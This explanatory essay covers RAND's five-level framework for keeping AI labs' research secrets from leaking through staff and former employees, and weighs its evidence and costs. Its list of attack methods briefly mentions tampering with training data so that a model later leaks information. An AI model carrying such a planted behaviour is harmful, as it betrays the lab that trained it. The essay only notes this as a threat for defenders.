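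The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 must also do everything in the first three. Much of the framework concerns computers, buildings and suppliers. The table shows the main rules for staff.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | NDAs that explicitly cover algorithmic insights |
| 2 | Lone professionals | Exit procedures, security training, sharing research only with teams that need it, protection for whistleblowers |
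| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Compartments with their own NDAs, background screening of new staff, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Routine state operations | Review of papers, blog posts and social media, limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships that could expose someone to pressure |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | A government clearance or equivalent check, no remote work, possibly living on site |

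The compartments at level 3 closely resemble those for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Each has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of people allowed access, and an NDA that names it. At level 5, the buildings would have to meet the intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold SCI.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already meet the first two levels, and they compare the third to what defence contractors do. They call the last two "a fundamentally different mode of operation" that would probably require government help. They do not say which insights deserve which level, so each lab has to decide.

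### The evidence behind the levels

The framework is based mainly on expert opinion. Twenty people took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants answered yes or no on whether each class of attacker could use each method of attack and whether the proposed defences would work. The team combined these answers into scores from one to five.

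The team identified 44 methods of attack, from phishing emails to a military takeover of the building. Of these, 38 came from the study of model weights. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people at work, and one involves tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information. The other two are former employees and "elicitation", in which somebody steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret.

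The RAND study is useful evidence of what security specialists worry about, but nobody tested its five levels against real attackers. Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better able to judge threats than how much the defences would disrupt research. Readers also cannot check how far the experts agreed about a particular threat, because the appendix cited for the full scores is about compartments and contains no scores.

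Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those with a background in intelligence mostly considered them essential. Nearly all participants agreed that insiders and human spying were among the main risks.

### What former employees take with them

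The experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. An amateur who cannot break into a lab's servers can still talk to somebody who used to work there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list reasons a former employee might reveal secrets, including ideology, a better job at a competitor, and carelessness.

They add that many former employees may not realise that what they know is a secret. After a year of using a method every day, a researcher could easily come to think of it as common sense. An NDA then does little to protect the method, because the signer has to recognise a secret to keep it.

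For departing staff, RAND recommends NDAs, screening, and a clear explanation of what could happen if they share secrets. Its example is a man whom the Justice Department accused in 2025 of uploading Google's secrets before he left to start his own firm. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series on advanced AI by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the original indictment. According to the indictment, the man pasted Google's source files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Level 3 includes controls on copying and uploading that could catch this, but they would not catch someone who had read the same files and remembered the main idea.

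### What still applies after someone leaves

Level 1 requires an NDA, and no higher level binds a former researcher by more than that. At level 2, the lab cuts off a departing researcher's access, takes back devices, has the researcher confirm that no data remains in personal accounts, and reminds the researcher of continuing duties. The compartment NDAs at level 3 identify more precisely what is secret, which could help in court because California judges have refused to enforce agreements that cover nearly everything a person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how long any of these promises should last.

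Neither the "exit screening" at level 4 nor the "cooling-off periods" at level 5 applies to people who resign, despite the names. Exit screening means searching people as they walk out of a secure workspace, and cooling-off periods are for staff who move from one compartment to another inside the lab.

Publication review at level 4 covers staff, but nothing in RAND's framework requires former staff to submit their writing. In this respect it is much weaker than the CIA's review, which lasts for life. The travel limits at level 5 also apply only to staff with access to the most sensitive insights. A government clearance could impose lifelong duties under SF 312, but those would normally cover a lab's own methods only if Congress passed a new law.

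These omissions are partly deliberate, because the RAND team limited itself to measures that developers can carry out on their own. A lab in California also could not enforce a non-compete, though it could still ask former staff to show it their papers before publication.

### A researcher who resigns

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company called FrontierOrg. Its training team developed a "recipe", a combination of techniques and settings that lets the company train a model with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr Chen is on a different team, which chooses training data. To decide what data to collect next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

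The RAND scenario follows her request at each level and ends when she gets an answer. The table extends the scenario to show what she would remember if she then resigned and took a similar job at a rival lab.

| Level | What FrontierOrg gave her | What she remembers about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The techniques, and perhaps some exact settings |
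| 1 | Access to the full recipe in an internal repository | The same |
| 2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | The summary |
| 3 | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a monitored channel | The summary |
| 4 | A similar summary, which two people approved and which carries a hidden marker | The summary |
| 5 | A similar summary, which staff carried by hand between isolated buildings | The summary, but not who works on the recipe |

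Most of the benefit comes at level 2, when a team leader decides that Dr Chen needs only a summary, which puts very little burden on FrontierOrg. Levels 3 to 5 make it much harder for a spy to steal the recipe through her account or her team's computers, but they hardly change what she knows when she leaves. The hidden marker can identify a leaked document but not something she says from memory.

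One measure at level 4 might occasionally work against leaks of secrets that people carry in their memory. A lab can give different people slightly altered versions of a recipe and watch for the alterations to appear elsewhere. If Dr Chen had received a false setting and her new employer published it, FrontierOrg would know where it came from. But her new employer would probably never publish it, and false settings could spoil the work of FrontierOrg's own researchers.

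Dr Chen's summary would also help a competitor, which would learn that certain data makes training far more efficient and so know where to look. And she would still know all of her own team's methods for choosing data, because she needed them to do her job.

The loss would be much bigger if a colleague who helped invent the recipe resigned, because compartments separate teams from each other but cannot keep a researcher from knowing her own work. She would know the recipe whatever the lab's security level, and only her NDA and trade secret law would discourage her from using it. The higher levels would at least have kept her from learning FrontierOrg's other secrets.

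How much a researcher who changed labs could pass on would depend largely on how complex the recipe was. She could explain a simple idea in a few minutes but could not recite tens of thousands of lines of code, although knowing how the system worked would help her build another. The RAND team points out that a stolen recipe is useful only to somebody with enough chips, data and engineers, which a rival frontier lab would have and a small criminal group would lack.

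### How many people leave with a secret

Nobody seems to publish a reliable figure for how often researchers change labs, and the RAND team does not estimate one. Some researchers stay only a short time. Xuechen Li left xAI after about seventeen months, and Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months. Both cases made the news, so they may not be typical.

Competitors try to recruit each other's staff. Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on a Google paper about its Gemini models and offered them very senior jobs. He does not say how many accepted.

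He estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough. Compartments can limit access to the people who need those details, so that fewer people know them when they leave. If, for illustration, one researcher in ten leaves each year, cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 would reduce the number who leave with the details from about 100 a year to about three.

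### How quickly the secrets lose value

A research secret can lose its value because somebody finds a better method or because a competitor discovers the same one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat both as part of an insight's "shelf life". One can happen long before the other. The transformer stopped being secret when Google researchers published it in 2017, but labs still use it.

According to research RAND cites, better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If competitors keep improving at that pace, a method that halves the computing power needed for training gives its owner a lead of roughly eight months, and one that cuts it to a quarter gives a lead of roughly sixteen. The eight-month figure is an average for the whole field, from years when labs published far more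 of their methods than they do now. A competitor could also find the same method at any time, which would end the lead.

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a more recent and shorter estimate. The author guessed that access to one company's private information was about as helpful as seeing what outsiders would know two and a half months later, rumours included. AI company staff whom the author asked gave similar answers, but this was not a proper survey. The guess is about understanding where AI is going, so an engineer who wanted to copy a particular method might gain more from inside access.

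The best private models are about three to six months ahead of those that anyone can download, according to Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT and cited the research organisation Epoch AI in Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. That lead reflects everything that goes into a model, and competitors can narrow it without hiring anybody. In distillation, for example, they send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reported that one group had allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works.

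These figures measure different things, but they all suggest that a typical training method gives a lab an advantage for months or, at most, a few years. Methods that make AI dangerous may need to stay secret for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model anyone can download. If such a technique helped people build weapons, keeping it from the public could still matter after every major lab had discovered it.

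### How DeepMind reviews its researchers' papers

At least one lab already reviews its researchers' papers before publication, which the RAND framework recommends at level 4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

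A six-month embargo is sensible if most methods stay valuable for less than a year. DeepMind's non-competes for researchers who did not manage others also commonly lasted about six months. The CIA's reviewers delay authors mainly because reviewing takes time, whereas DeepMind delays papers to keep its lead. DeepMind also has an advantage over a government agency because its reviewers work in the field and can judge what would help a competitor.

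DeepMind also holds back comparisons with competitors' models that make Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Such comparisons may contain no technical secrets. Critics of the government's reviews would recognise this problem. Agencies are supposed to ignore embarrassment when they review a book, but a company can suppress a paper for any commercial reason.

Researchers may also dislike the restrictions enough to leave. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former DeepMind researcher who complained that the company now cared more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good".

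### Aschenbrenner's case for strict secrecy

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued for much stricter controls. He thought protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting model weights, because the models of 2024 would soon be obsolete but labs were already developing the methods behind their successors. In his view, keeping those methods from China could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs.

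He did not believe companies could resist a determined state alone. A government can vet staff intensively and threaten them with prison if they leak. His proposals resemble RAND's level 5, with clearances, secure buildings and strict separation between teams, but he also called for "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He did not say what people would be less free to leave. If he meant their jobs, the idea goes beyond anything in the RAND framework and would conflict with the laws that protect a researcher's right to change employers.

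Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms as proof that companies can keep valuable ideas secret. People in the industry had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage, but he did not say how the firms kept that advantage. A trading firm outside California may be able to enforce a non-compete, so its success does not show that a lab in San Francisco could do the same with an NDA.

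Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, reached a similar conclusion about the most dangerous systems. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* proposes clearances for people who work on high-risk models and a new classification system that would make the methods behind those models state secrets. Low-risk models would stay largely unregulated, which would spare most of the industry. But training methods are rarely specific to one model, so a lab might develop a method for a low-risk model and only later discover that it also improves a high-risk one.

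Aschenbrenner predicted that, without better security, crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public evidence does not show whether he was right. He had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and a gap of three to six months is far smaller than that. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could distillation or independent discovery.

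The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good reason to take independent discovery seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of its own innovations. (The company's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.) If Chinese labs can invent such methods themselves, American researchers' silence will delay them less than Aschenbrenner hoped.

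### What strict secrecy would cost

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that security slows research. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors. But if every American lab accepts the same slowdown, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps a lead that it would otherwise lose to theft.

The argument depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which he did not support with evidence. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed that outside auditors examine AI models in secure rooms, left open whether working there would reduce productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of two or even ten. A lab slowed by 10 per cent loses about five weeks of progress a year. If security halved the pace of research, the lab would lose six months a year, as much as the upper estimate of its lead over freely available models. It could then lose more by protecting its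 secrets than by letting some of them leak.

Dr Chen's request shows why research would be slower at level 5 than at level 2. At level 2, a team leader sends her a summary. At level 5, she cannot contact the other team because she does not know who is on it. Her question goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical details. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device under a two-person rule. If the answer is unclear, she has to start again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this separation to be particularly disruptive to AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

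Level 5 would also make recruitment harder. Under one version, only Americans with security clearances could work with the most sensitive insights, which would exclude talented foreign staff. Others might refuse to live on site or accept travel limits. The RAND team does not estimate how many people a lab would lose. Some academics have turned down national security jobs over lifelong prepublication review alone, and level 5 would disrupt daily life far more.

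A lab that imposed these rules before its competitors did could make its problem worse, because researchers who disliked them could take their knowledge to a less restrictive lab. Common rules for all American labs would remove that incentive to switch between them, but researchers could still go abroad.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. A lab may have to decide long before it knows what it will be protecting, because secure buildings and cleared staff can take years to arrange, and many of its current insights will be out of date by then.
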